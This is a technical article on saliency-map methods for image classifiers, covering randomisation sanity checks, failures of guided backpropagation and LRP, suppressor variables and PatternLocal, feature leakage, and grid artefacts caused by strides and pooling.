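An edge detector uses a fixed formula, with no network or training data, to mark places where brightness changes sharply. Adebayo and colleagues placed its output beside the maps for three ImageNet photographs, and the maps from guided backpropagation and its variants resembled it most. ImageNet photographs usually show one object near the middle, with a clear outline. A viewer who expects the network to rely on the bird in a photograph sees a drawing of the bird and takes it as confirmation, although the same drawing would appear for a network that had learned nothing.

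Convolution can produce edges without any training. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a network that slides one 3 by 3 filter $w$ over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Writing $a$ for 1 where a unit is active and 0 where it is not, the gradient at a pixel away from the border is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{p,\,q\,\in\,\{-1,0,1\}} w_{pq}\, a_{i+p,\,j+q}$$

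The image affects the gradient only by determining which nearby units are active. In an even region they are all active or all inactive, so the gradient is constant. It changes at an edge, where only some of them are active. The table shows this for six pixels from the middle of a longer row, using the arbitrary filter (2, −3, 2).

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
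| Unit active? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | −1 | 1 |

The unit centred on pixel 4 is inactive because 2 × 0.1 − 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = −0.3. That one inactive unit changes the gradient at three pixels, and the map gets a bright line where the picture has an edge.

Adebayo and colleagues only suggested that something similar might happen in deeper networks. For plain gradients, the effect mostly disappears when there are many random filters. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that the gradient map of a random three-layer convolutional network with enough filters is approximately noise, and they also saw a noisy gradient map in a random VGG-16.

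Methods that multiply by the input can reproduce the picture through the multiplication alone. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random vectors and found that the image dominated the product, especially for images of digits, whose background pixels are zero.

### How some methods lose the upper layers

The upper layers turn general visual patterns into a decision for one class. A map that does not depend on them cannot explain why a network chose "cat" over "dog". Sixt and colleagues found this failure in most methods they tested that alter the backward pass. One of these is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which takes the class's logit and shares it out among the units of the layer below, then among those of the next layer, until it reaches the pixels. A popular version keeps only positive contributions:

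$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{(w_{ij}h_j)^+}{\sum_k (w_{ik}h_k)^+}\, R_i$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ in the lower layer, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ in the layer above, $R_i$ is the share that unit $i$ received, and the plus sign replaces negative numbers with zero. Each step down therefore multiplies the list of shares by a matrix with no negative entries.

Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the product of a growing chain of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. The map at the input is then the same whatever signal the upper layers pass down, except for its overall magnitude and possibly its sign. Scaling the map for display removes the difference in magnitude.

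The effect appears quickly. Suppose every layer multiplies by the first matrix below, and the signal from the upper layers is (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog".

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

After one layer the signals are (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are easy to tell apart. After two they are (5, 4) and (4, 5). After six they are (365, 364) and (364, 365), and no viewer could distinguish the resulting pictures. The second matrix has a negative entry, and it keeps the two signals at right angles for any number of layers. Negative entries do not guarantee this, since a common version of LRP that lets some negative contributions through also converged.

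Real networks have a limited number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how far the convergence goes in practice. Using 200 images for each network, they started pairs of random signals at the top of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and propagated them back towards the input. With nearly all the altered methods, the two signals ended up pointing in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. These methods also produced almost the same map for a randomly chosen class as for the correct one. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods.

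DeepLIFT, which replaces derivatives with differences from a reference image, was one of the exceptions. It mixes positive and negative scores as it passes them back through the layers. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, as their theory predicted, which is good evidence that they had found the cause. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM avoid the problem because they don't change the rules of backpropagation.

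Guided backpropagation maps also fail to depend on the upper layers for a different reason, which Nie and colleagues explained. A filter is active only if it matches the image patch under it at least slightly. The average of many random filters that match the same patch looks like the patch, because their other components cancel. Guided backpropagation adds up active filters using only non-negative coefficients, so it rebuilds the image whichever class the user selects. Ordinary backpropagation uses coefficients of both signs, so the weighted filters cancel to noise. For colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels, on the order of 1,000 filters are enough to bring the error in estimating the patch below 0.1.

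In a trained network, guided backpropagation copies only part of the input image. The first filters of VGG-16 respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges drop out. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers but randomised the layers above them, the guided backpropagation map barely changed. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

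Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, point out that Nie and colleagues' argument does not cover LRP and that the rank-one result does not cover guided backpropagation. Their explanation for both methods is that each drops terms that would pull the backward signal away from the layer's own activations, so the signal lines up more closely with the input, even when the weights are random. They prove that the map approaches the input for a random network with one hidden layer, and use experiments to support their explanation for trained networks.

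### The dispute over the checks

The workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported that random and trained networks give similar maps. *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) raised the first objection, which concerned the scores' minus signs. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients scores them all zero whatever the network, and so many shared zeros push the rank correlation between the unsigned scores close to 1.

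When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 after they randomised the output layer, and stayed there. Multiplying digits by pure noise gave a correlation of 0.42, so the remaining similarity came from the input. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* then reported both signed and unsigned figures, and little disagreement remains about the numbers. It is still unclear what a viewer notices. Displaying absolute values discards the signs, which are the part of an Integrated Gradients map that responds most to the weights. It is therefore sensible to run the check on the map as people will see it.

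Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of tasks. A digit is the only thing in its image, so a correct map highlights the digit, and a random network's map may well do the same. Similarity between the two maps is therefore weak evidence about the method. They designed tasks where the two maps ought to differ. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from a chosen group of classes. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to about 77% accuracy. For this trained network, plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the photograph that determined the label, while maps from a random network highlighted both photographs.

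They concluded that the check gives no reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation. Their evidence, a set of example maps, is compatible with the findings of Sixt and colleagues, because fine-tuning can change the lower layers, on which guided backpropagation does depend. The experiment shows that guided backpropagation responds to training in some tasks, but not that it can separate one class from another in the same network. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that a method's result can vary a lot with the model and the task.

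Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, went after the measurement itself. SSIM includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a window, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the score. A method that drew fresh noise every time would therefore do about as well as possible. Gradients of ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, so their low SSIM may owe something to the noise as well as to the weights.

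Binder and colleagues also argued that even a faithful map should stay partly the same when the top layers are random. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, whatever their weights. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Their theorem considers two equally large groups of units with random weights, where one group's activations are at least ten times the other's. When the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group outweighs it at most about 3% of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. In a ResNet-34, which has skip connections, the logits before and after randomising a single layer were clearly correlated.

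Binder and colleagues began to doubt the ranking from randomisation tests because another kind of test gave the opposite ranking. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies, one after another, and tracked the fall in class probability. On three networks and 1,000 ImageNet images, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. This doesn't show that guided backpropagation is useful for debugging, because when a photograph has one object, a map of its outlines will find regions whose removal lowers the class probability, even if the map would be the same for any class. Binder and colleagues also call blurring an imperfect test, because it creates partly implausible images. They recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the map, and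 never to rank methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the check in two ways. Their "smooth" version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, and randomises from the bottom layer up. Gradient-based methods did worse once the averaging removed some of their noise. On VGG-16, the largest SSIM gap between methods narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34.

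Their "efficient" version drops the comparison between maps. It sorts the scores in a map into bins and computes the entropy $\xi$, which is higher when the scores spread more evenly over the bins. It does this once for the trained network's map $e$ and once for the fully random network's map $\hat e$:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

A positive $q$ means that the map became more disordered when the network did. This version ranked guided backpropagation above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, reversing the original result. However, the entropy does not depend on where the scores are, so a map whose bright patch moved from the bird to an empty corner would score zero.

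Randomising from the bottom also has a drawback. The known failure of guided backpropagation and LRP concerns the upper layers, and a test that randomises the lower layers first cannot isolate that failure. Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the three versions on a scale up to 1. The revised checks usually scored higher than the original, but every score was between about 0.52 and 0.74, and many of the differences were within the error.

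The maps from all ten methods tested, including guided backpropagation, changed at least somewhat when the network was randomised. A yes-or-no test that counts any change as a pass therefore excludes almost none of the methods people use. Testing whether a map depends on particular layers is more informative.

### What a pass rules out

*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 textbook, describes the check as a minimum requirement for any explanation method. Papers that introduce new methods often report passing it, but they interpret the result differently. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) concludes from falling rank correlations that its maps are sensitive to the model's parameters, which is what the test measures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Low similarity does not show this, because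 a program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and draw the output as a map. Every change to the weights would produce a completely different map, so the program would pass both checks even though its maps contained no information about the image.

Passing a different test doesn't show that a map depends on the trained network either. Guided backpropagation gave stable maps when Kindermans and colleagues shifted the pixel coding, but it fails this check.

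The most useful version of this check for a practitioner has two short steps. The first is to reset only the last layer of a copy of the network, recompute the map with the usual display settings, and compare it with the original. The second is to compute the map for a different class on the intact network. If neither step changes the picture much, the map cannot explain why the network chose this class, and it could not reveal that a programming error had reset the upper layers. It might still locate low-level patterns, which may be enough for some uses, such as Sixt and colleagues' example of brain scans in Alzheimer's disease. Optimised images need a comparable check.

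If the map does change, the practitioner can rule out that it only traces the photograph's edges, but cannot yet conclude that the highlighted pixels matter to the class. Plain gradients pass this test because they are the exact derivatives of the network's output, but a derivative can be large at a pixel that carries no information about the class.

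## Why large gradients can fall on pixels that say nothing about the class

A network can classify every image correctly and still have large gradients at uninformative pixels, for at least two reasons. It may need an uninformative pixel to cancel noise in an informative one, or it may be sensitive to a pixel because it carries the class signal in other images. In both cases the gradient is correct, but it doesn't show where the class information is.

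### Inputs that cancel noise

Suppose a classifier has to recover a label $z$, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, from two inputs:

$$x_1 = z + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

Here $n$ is noise unrelated to the label. In a photograph, $x_1$ might be the brightness of a spot on the object and $x_2$ the brightness of the wall behind it, which changes only with the lighting. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) gives background lighting as an example of this kind of input.

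$x_2$ is independent of the label, so it is useless for predicting the label on its own. If $n$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, $x_1$ isn't much better, since its sign matches the label only 63% of the time. But $x_1 - x_2$ equals $z$ exactly, so a classifier with weights (1, −1) is always right. Its gradient is also (1, −1), so a map of absolute values shows the two inputs as equally important. Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor variable.

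The classifier uses $x_2$. When $z = -1$ and $n = 3$, the inputs are $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$, and the output is −1, which is correct. Setting $x_2$ to 0 changes the output to 2, which flips the predicted label.

An input can be independent of the label and still help a classifier determine it. *cc-Shapley* (2026) treats suppression as a form of collider bias, in which two unrelated causes become related once we know their common effect. Here, the label and the noise together produce $x_1$. If $x_1$ is 2, then noise of 3 means the label is −1, and noise of 1 means it is 1. A classifier that has $x_1$ can therefore use $x_2$ to determine the label, though $x_2$ alone gives no information about it.

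The problem came to attention through brain recordings, where researchers often take a classifier's large weights as a sign that a brain region is involved in a task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place. One of their examples gives the uninformative input the larger weight. The average input is (1.5, 0) for one class and (−1.5, 0) for the other, and the noise within each class has the covariance matrix

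$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second input has the same distribution in both classes. The best classifier has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$ times the difference between the class averages, which is (1, 2). The best classifier is right 93% of the time using only the first input, 50% using only the second, and 99% using both.

### From weights to patterns

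Weights describe how to combine the inputs to extract a signal. Haufe and colleagues proposed converting them into what they call a pattern, which describes how strongly the extracted signal appears in each input. Let $\hat s = w^\top x$ be the classifier's output, with all variables shifted to have an average of zero. The pattern is the vector $a$ for which

$$x = a\,\hat s + \varepsilon$$

where the remainder $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with $\hat s$. Taking the covariance of both sides with $\hat s$ removes $\varepsilon$ and leaves $\mathrm{Cov}(x, \hat s) = a\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)$. Since $\hat s$ is $w^\top x$, the left side equals $\Sigma_x w$, where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Therefore

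$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}$$

In the first example the label has variance 1. Writing $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the noise gives

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 1+\sigma^2 & \sigma^2 \\ \sigma^2 & \sigma^2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The output also has variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), and the suppressor gets zero however strong the noise is. The conversion also works for the weights (1, 2), but $\Sigma_x$ must then include the variation between the classes as well as the noise within them. The variation between the classes adds 2.25 to the top-left entry of $\Sigma$, and multiplying the resulting $\Sigma_x$ by the weights gives (2.67, 0).

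If the inputs are uncorrelated, $\Sigma_x$ is zero off the diagonal and the conversion only rescales each weight. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so weights and patterns can look very different for images.

Patterns can mislead in the opposite direction, because they show where the signal appears in the data, which is not always where the classifier gets it. Suppose the first example had a third input, $x_3 = z$, with a classifier weight of 0. The covariance of $x_3$ with the output is 1, so the pattern would be (1, 0, 1), although no change to $x_3$ could affect the output.

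### Which methods credit a suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what many methods do with a slightly more general version of the example. The noise in the two inputs has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, and the best classifier's weights satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

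The suppressor therefore has the larger gradient whenever $|c|\,s_1$ exceeds $s_2$. Integrated Gradients, LIME and common forms of SHAP also assign importance to it. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's output around one input, and SHAP divides the output among the inputs using a rule from game theory.

Tests that alter the input also assign importance to the suppressor. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles one input's values across the dataset and measures how much worse the predictions get. This makes maps harder to evaluate, because researchers often judge them by whether removing the highlighted pixels harms the prediction. A map that left out the suppressor would score lower on such a test.

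The table gives scores for the earlier case, with inputs 2 and 3 and an output of −1.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | −3 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 2 | −3 |
| Change in output after setting the input to 0 | −2 | 3 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

All the methods that gave the suppressor exactly zero, including the pattern, used statistics of the training data. A plain gradient is computed from only the network and the image, without information about how the inputs vary together. Wilming and colleagues proved their results for a linear classifier with two inputs, which shows that a method can fail but not how often it fails on photographs.

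### Patterns for deep networks

A deep network has no single weight vector to convert into a pattern. PatternNet, which Kindermans and others introduced in 2018, instead estimates a pattern for each unit and uses the patterns in place of the weights on the backward pass. Its companion, PatternAttribution, multiplies each weight by the corresponding entry of the pattern. In the two-input example, this gives (1 × 1, −1 × 0), or (1, 0). Wilming and colleagues confirm that this removes the suppressor in the linear case. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) reports that the two methods have shown weaknesses on non-linear tests and introduces an alternative called PatternLocal.

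PatternLocal begins with a linear approximation to the network around one image, obtained from LIME or the gradient. It then runs the training images through this approximation, giving more weight to images that resemble the one in question, and calculates how each input varies with the result:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, \tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda}, \qquad \tilde y = w^\top x$$

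The constant $\lambda$ keeps the estimate stable when few training images are nearby. Gjølbye and colleagues use the approximation's output $\tilde y$ instead of the true label because using the label would produce an explanation of the task rather than the network.

The example used to illustrate PatternLocal has two independent signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and noise $d$. The inputs are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The function $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$ removes the noise and gives $s_1 s_2$. Its gradient is $(s_2,\ s_1,\ s_1 - s_2)$, which is (−1, 2, 3) when $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = -1$. The largest value belongs to the suppressor $x_3$, which contains only noise. PatternLocal's result is proportional to (−1, 2, 0).

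That calculation uses the covariance of the whole dataset, so it holds only when the neighbourhood is wide. In a very narrow neighbourhood, the weighted inputs spread about equally in all directions, so their covariance is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and the pattern reduces to the gradient. The neighbourhood must therefore be small enough for the linear approximation to hold but large enough to show how the noise is correlated.

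Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a set of 64 by 64 pixel images containing shapes like Tetris pieces in background noise. Because the images are artificial, their designers know which pixels carry the class. In half of the test conditions the noise is smooth, so pixels near a shape share its noise and can act as suppressors. PatternLocal's maps were closer to the true shapes than those of the other attribution methods when the label depended on a combination of two shapes, or when the shapes moved and rotated. With moving shapes in smooth noise, however, simple edge detectors did as well or better. In a separate experiment, they gradually replaced independent noise with smooth noise. The other methods got worse and PatternLocal stayed stable, which suggests that its advantage comes from handling suppressors.

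PatternLocal had mixed results on brain scans with artificial lesions. The score is the distance between the map and the true lesions, so lower is better. Over the whole image, PatternLocal scored 0.166, behind plain gradients at 0.124 and Integrated Gradients at 0.101. When Gjølbye and colleagues counted only regions with importance above 0.9, PatternLocal scored best at 0.102, and the next best method scored 0.158. Even then, Integrated Gradients placed a larger share of its importance inside the lesions on average, although its results varied greatly between images.

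The comparison may also make PatternLocal look better than it would be in practice, because Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings on separate images for which the correct map was known. Plain gradients have no settings, so they couldn't benefit from this tuning. Someone debugging a real classifier couldn't tune PatternLocal this way, because the correct map isn't known. PatternLocal also needs training images that line up with one another, as brain scans do and ordinary photographs usually don't.

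### Is a highlighted suppressor an error?

Wilming and colleagues treat it as one. They propose that an input should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, because people assume this when told that a pixel matters. A pathologist will naturally take a highlighted region of a tissue image as a sign of disease. A practitioner could also mistake a suppressor for a shortcut and remove it. In the first example, with noise of standard deviation 3, that would cut the accuracy from 100% to 63%.

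In defence of the gradient, it correctly shows that the output changes when $x_2$ changes. A map that scored $x_2$ at zero would hide a dependence that can cause failures. Suppose new photographs show a wall under different lights from the object, so that the noise in $x_2$ no longer matches the noise in $x_1$. If both noises have the same standard deviation, the classifier's accuracy drops to 59%, which is lower than with $x_1$ alone. The gradient shows the dependence on $x_2$ that makes this failure possible, while the pattern computed on the old data does not.

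The association rule also fails when a label depends on a combination of inputs. In the example with $s_1 s_2$, the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ together carry the whole signal, but each alone is independent of the label, so both would count as unimportant if the rule were applied strictly. Wilming and colleagues left data with such interactions to future work.

When debugging, it seems best to use the gradient without assuming that a bright pixel is related to the class. That relation is a property of the data, so checking it requires the labels. A practitioner can compare the highlighted region across classes in the training images. If it looks the same in every class, it may be a suppressor or matter only in combination with other pixels.

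Suppressors may explain little of what people see in real maps, though. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using three versions of the same photographs. One version had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, another had it on half of each, and the third had none. The networks trained on the uneven version learned to rely on the watermark. Their score for separating the classes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was equally common in both classes.

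All five attribution methods nevertheless gave a visible watermark about twice the average importance, whichever version the network was trained on. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45 to 67% of the variation in its importance, while whether it had been informative or merely present during training explained at most 3%. Its importance was highest for networks trained without watermarks.

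Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect how conspicuous something in the image is. When they reversed the brightness coding, so that white became 0 and black became 1, several methods gave the watermark less importance instead of more, including Integrated Gradients for two of the three kinds of network. This suggests part of the effect comes from multiplying by the input. They did not test plain gradients, which don't involve this multiplication. For the methods they tested, a bright watermark in a map is poor evidence that the network learned a shortcut.

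### Feature leakage

A large gradient can also fall on a part of the image that the network doesn't need even for removing noise. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) demonstrates this with a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image stacks two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other always contains the same square with lines through it. The digit is in the top block in half of the images.

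Standard networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly. Blanking out the square changed almost none of their predictions, whereas blanking out a suppressor can flip a prediction. Yet the gradient maps highlighted both the block containing the square and the block containing the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that this happened because other images have a digit in that position. A stroke painted over the square could look like part of a 0 or a 1 and change the score. They called the effect feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image highlights places where the class signal appears in other images. This description also fits the bright corner in the maps of unmarked photographs from Birchfield's network, which had learned to detect a white square there.

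To test the idea, Shah and colleagues built a second dataset with the digit always at the top. The gradient maps of networks trained on it highlighted the digit but not the square. The square was the same in both datasets, so its lines and edges could not have caused the earlier highlighting. When they moved the digits to the bottom, these networks' accuracy fell to about 55%, which shows that the networks had learned to detect digits only at the top.

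The gradients after training were at least ten times larger than those before training and uncorrelated with them, so the highlighting was not left over from the random starting weights. The leakage also appeared with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits.

Other attribution methods also highlighted the square's block, including Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, LRP and occlusion, which covers small patches one at a time and records the change in the output. The occlusion result suggests that the square had some influence on the logits, though rarely enough to change the predicted class. In adversarially trained networks, the gradient maps highlighted only the digit.

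### Why the gradient spreads evenly

Shah and colleagues proved a version of this result for a simplified dataset. Each input consists of $d$ blocks, and the label $y$ is 1 or −1. One block, chosen at random from the first half, contains the signal $y u$ plus a little noise, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length 1. All the other blocks contain only noise.

The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, in the limit of infinitely many units. Earlier work had shown that if training such a network converges, it reaches a max-margin classifier, one that makes its least confident correct answer as confident as possible for weights of a fixed overall size. Shah and colleagues proved that, when the noise is small enough, there is a max-margin classifier whose loss gradient satisfies

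$$\big\lVert \nabla_{x_j} L \big\rVert = \begin{cases} c > 0 & \text{for every block } j \text{ in the first half} \\ 0 & \text{for every block } j \text{ in the second half} \end{cases}$$

For a given input, the constant $c$ is the same for every block in the first half, so the gradient cannot show which of those blocks holds the signal.

The reason is easiest to see with ten blocks of one number each and no noise. An input with the label −1 might be (0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The first five numbers always add up to the label, so a network can classify perfectly by adding them. The derivative of that sum with respect to each of the five numbers is 1, whichever one holds the signal. These derivatives describe the network accurately, since changing the first number from 0 to 1 would raise the output, but they do not show that the first number contributed to this answer.

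The theorem proves that such a solution exists for a very wide, shallow network, but it doesn't cover deep networks. Shah and colleagues checked the result by training networks with 10,000 hidden units on the ten-number data, and found equal gradients on all five positions. Objects in photographs can appear almost anywhere in the frame, so a similar effect in a deep network could spread the gradient well beyond the object.

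### Do high-gradient pixels carry more information?

On ordinary photographs nobody knows exactly which pixels carry the class, so Shah and colleagues devised an indirect measure called DiffROAR. It adapts remove-and-retrain, a test that deletes pixels and trains a new network on what remains. They rank the pixel values in every image by the size of the trained network's gradient. They then make two altered copies of the dataset, one keeping only the top $k$ per cent of values and the other only the bottom $k$ per cent, with everything else set to zero. Finally, they train a new network of the same design on each copy and compare the test accuracies:

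$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{top } k\%) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

A positive value means that the high-gradient pixels carry more usable information about the class than the low-gradient ones. A random ranking scores zero on average.

| Dataset | Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Fully connected | Positive | Positive and larger |
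| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | Fully connected | Mostly no better than random | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet-50 | Negative for $k$ below 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 (photographs in 10 groups) | ResNet-18 | Negative for $k$ below 40% | Positive |

For the standard ResNets, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for learning the class than those with the largest, as long as the new networks saw fewer than 40% of the values. The adversarially trained networks scored even higher when they were trained against larger perturbations.

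Standard training did not always give negative scores. When Shah and colleagues tried three other convolutional designs, keeping 20% of the values, it gave scores of roughly −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, while adversarial training gave about 15. The evidence is therefore stronger for a gap between the two kinds of training than for the claim that standard gradients are worse than random.

DiffROAR assumes that the new networks learn the same features as the original, which Shah and colleagues acknowledge as its main limitation. It is also uninformative when the class signal is present throughout the image, because any selection of pixels then predicts the class equally well.

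Shah and colleagues offer feature leakage as a likely reason for the poor scores, but the leakage in their theorem would not produce negative ones. In the ten-number example, the signal is always among the five positions with large gradients, so DiffROAR is positive. Suppressors, however, can make it strongly negative. In Haufe and colleagues' example with weights (1, 2), keeping only the input with the larger gradient leaves the suppressor and gives 50% accuracy, while keeping only the other gives 93%. DiffROAR is then −43 points, even though the gradient describes the best possible classifier exactly. A negative score is good evidence that the brightest pixels are a poor guide to where the class information is, but the network may still use those pixels.

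## Telling artefacts from features in noise-like gradients

The gradient map of a standard network usually looks like speckle. Values jump between neighbouring pixels, often changing sign, and at best cluster loosely around the object. Suppressors may account for some of this, because cancelling the noise that neighbouring pixels share requires weights of opposite signs. The speckle could also come from the architecture, or be class information too fine for people to notice. The gradient is a correct derivative in every case, so checking the calculation will not distinguish between these explanations.

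A large derivative need not mean a large effect. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of adding a small, high-frequency sine wave, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope changes by up to 10. Ripples like this could fill a gradient map while barely affecting the predictions.

### Grid patterns from strides and pooling

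Convolutional classifiers shrink the image as it passes through the layers. One way to do this is a stride of 2, which means moving the filter two pixels at a time instead of one. Suppose a filter adds up three neighbouring pixels in a long row:

$$y_1 = x_1+x_2+x_3, \quad y_2 = x_3+x_4+x_5, \quad y_3 = x_5+x_6+x_7, \quad \dots$$

If the score is the sum of these outputs, pixel 3 counts twice because it contributes to both $y_1$ and $y_2$, while pixel 4 counts once.

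| Pixel | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient with a stride of 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient with a stride of 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The filter weights its three pixels equally, and the gradient does not depend on their brightness, so the alternation comes entirely from the stride. In two dimensions, the same kind of filter produces a grid whose largest values are four times its smallest. The signs can also alternate. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) describes a 2 by 2 filter with three weights of 1 and one of −1, which gives one pixel in every block of four a negative gradient, even though the image is uniform.

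The score really is twice as sensitive to pixel 3 as to pixel 4. The pattern is still an artefact, because it reflects where the filter lands and would be the same for any photograph. Weights of (0.5, 1, 0.5) would remove the pattern, but *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) points out that such a condition is difficult to meet exactly through training.

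ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 contain filters one pixel wide with a stride of 2, which skip some positions in their input. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) notes that only a quarter of the positions entering such a filter receive any gradient from it. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, so the gradient goes only to that value's position. If a window holds 0.30 and 0.31, the second position gets the whole gradient, and a tiny change in brightness can switch it to the first. Average pooling would split the gradient equally between them.

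According to *Feature Visualization* (Distill, 2017), every strided convolution or pooling step creates its own checkerboard pattern in the gradient's magnitude. A network that reduces a 224-pixel image to a 7 by 7 grid halves its resolution five times, so patterns that repeat every 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels can overlap, and the result may not look like a grid.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured how much of the gradient lies in high frequencies, meaning patterns that change over a few pixels. As they followed the gradient back through a ResNet-50, the high-frequency share jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend, so at least part of this high-frequency content does not come from training. Replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced the high-frequency content.

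They then removed all frequencies above a cut-off before computing the maps. To judge the result, they inserted pixels into a blank image in order of importance, deleted them from the photograph in the same order, and compared the class probabilities as the pixels changed. A higher score is better.

| Method, on ResNet-50 | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
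| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |

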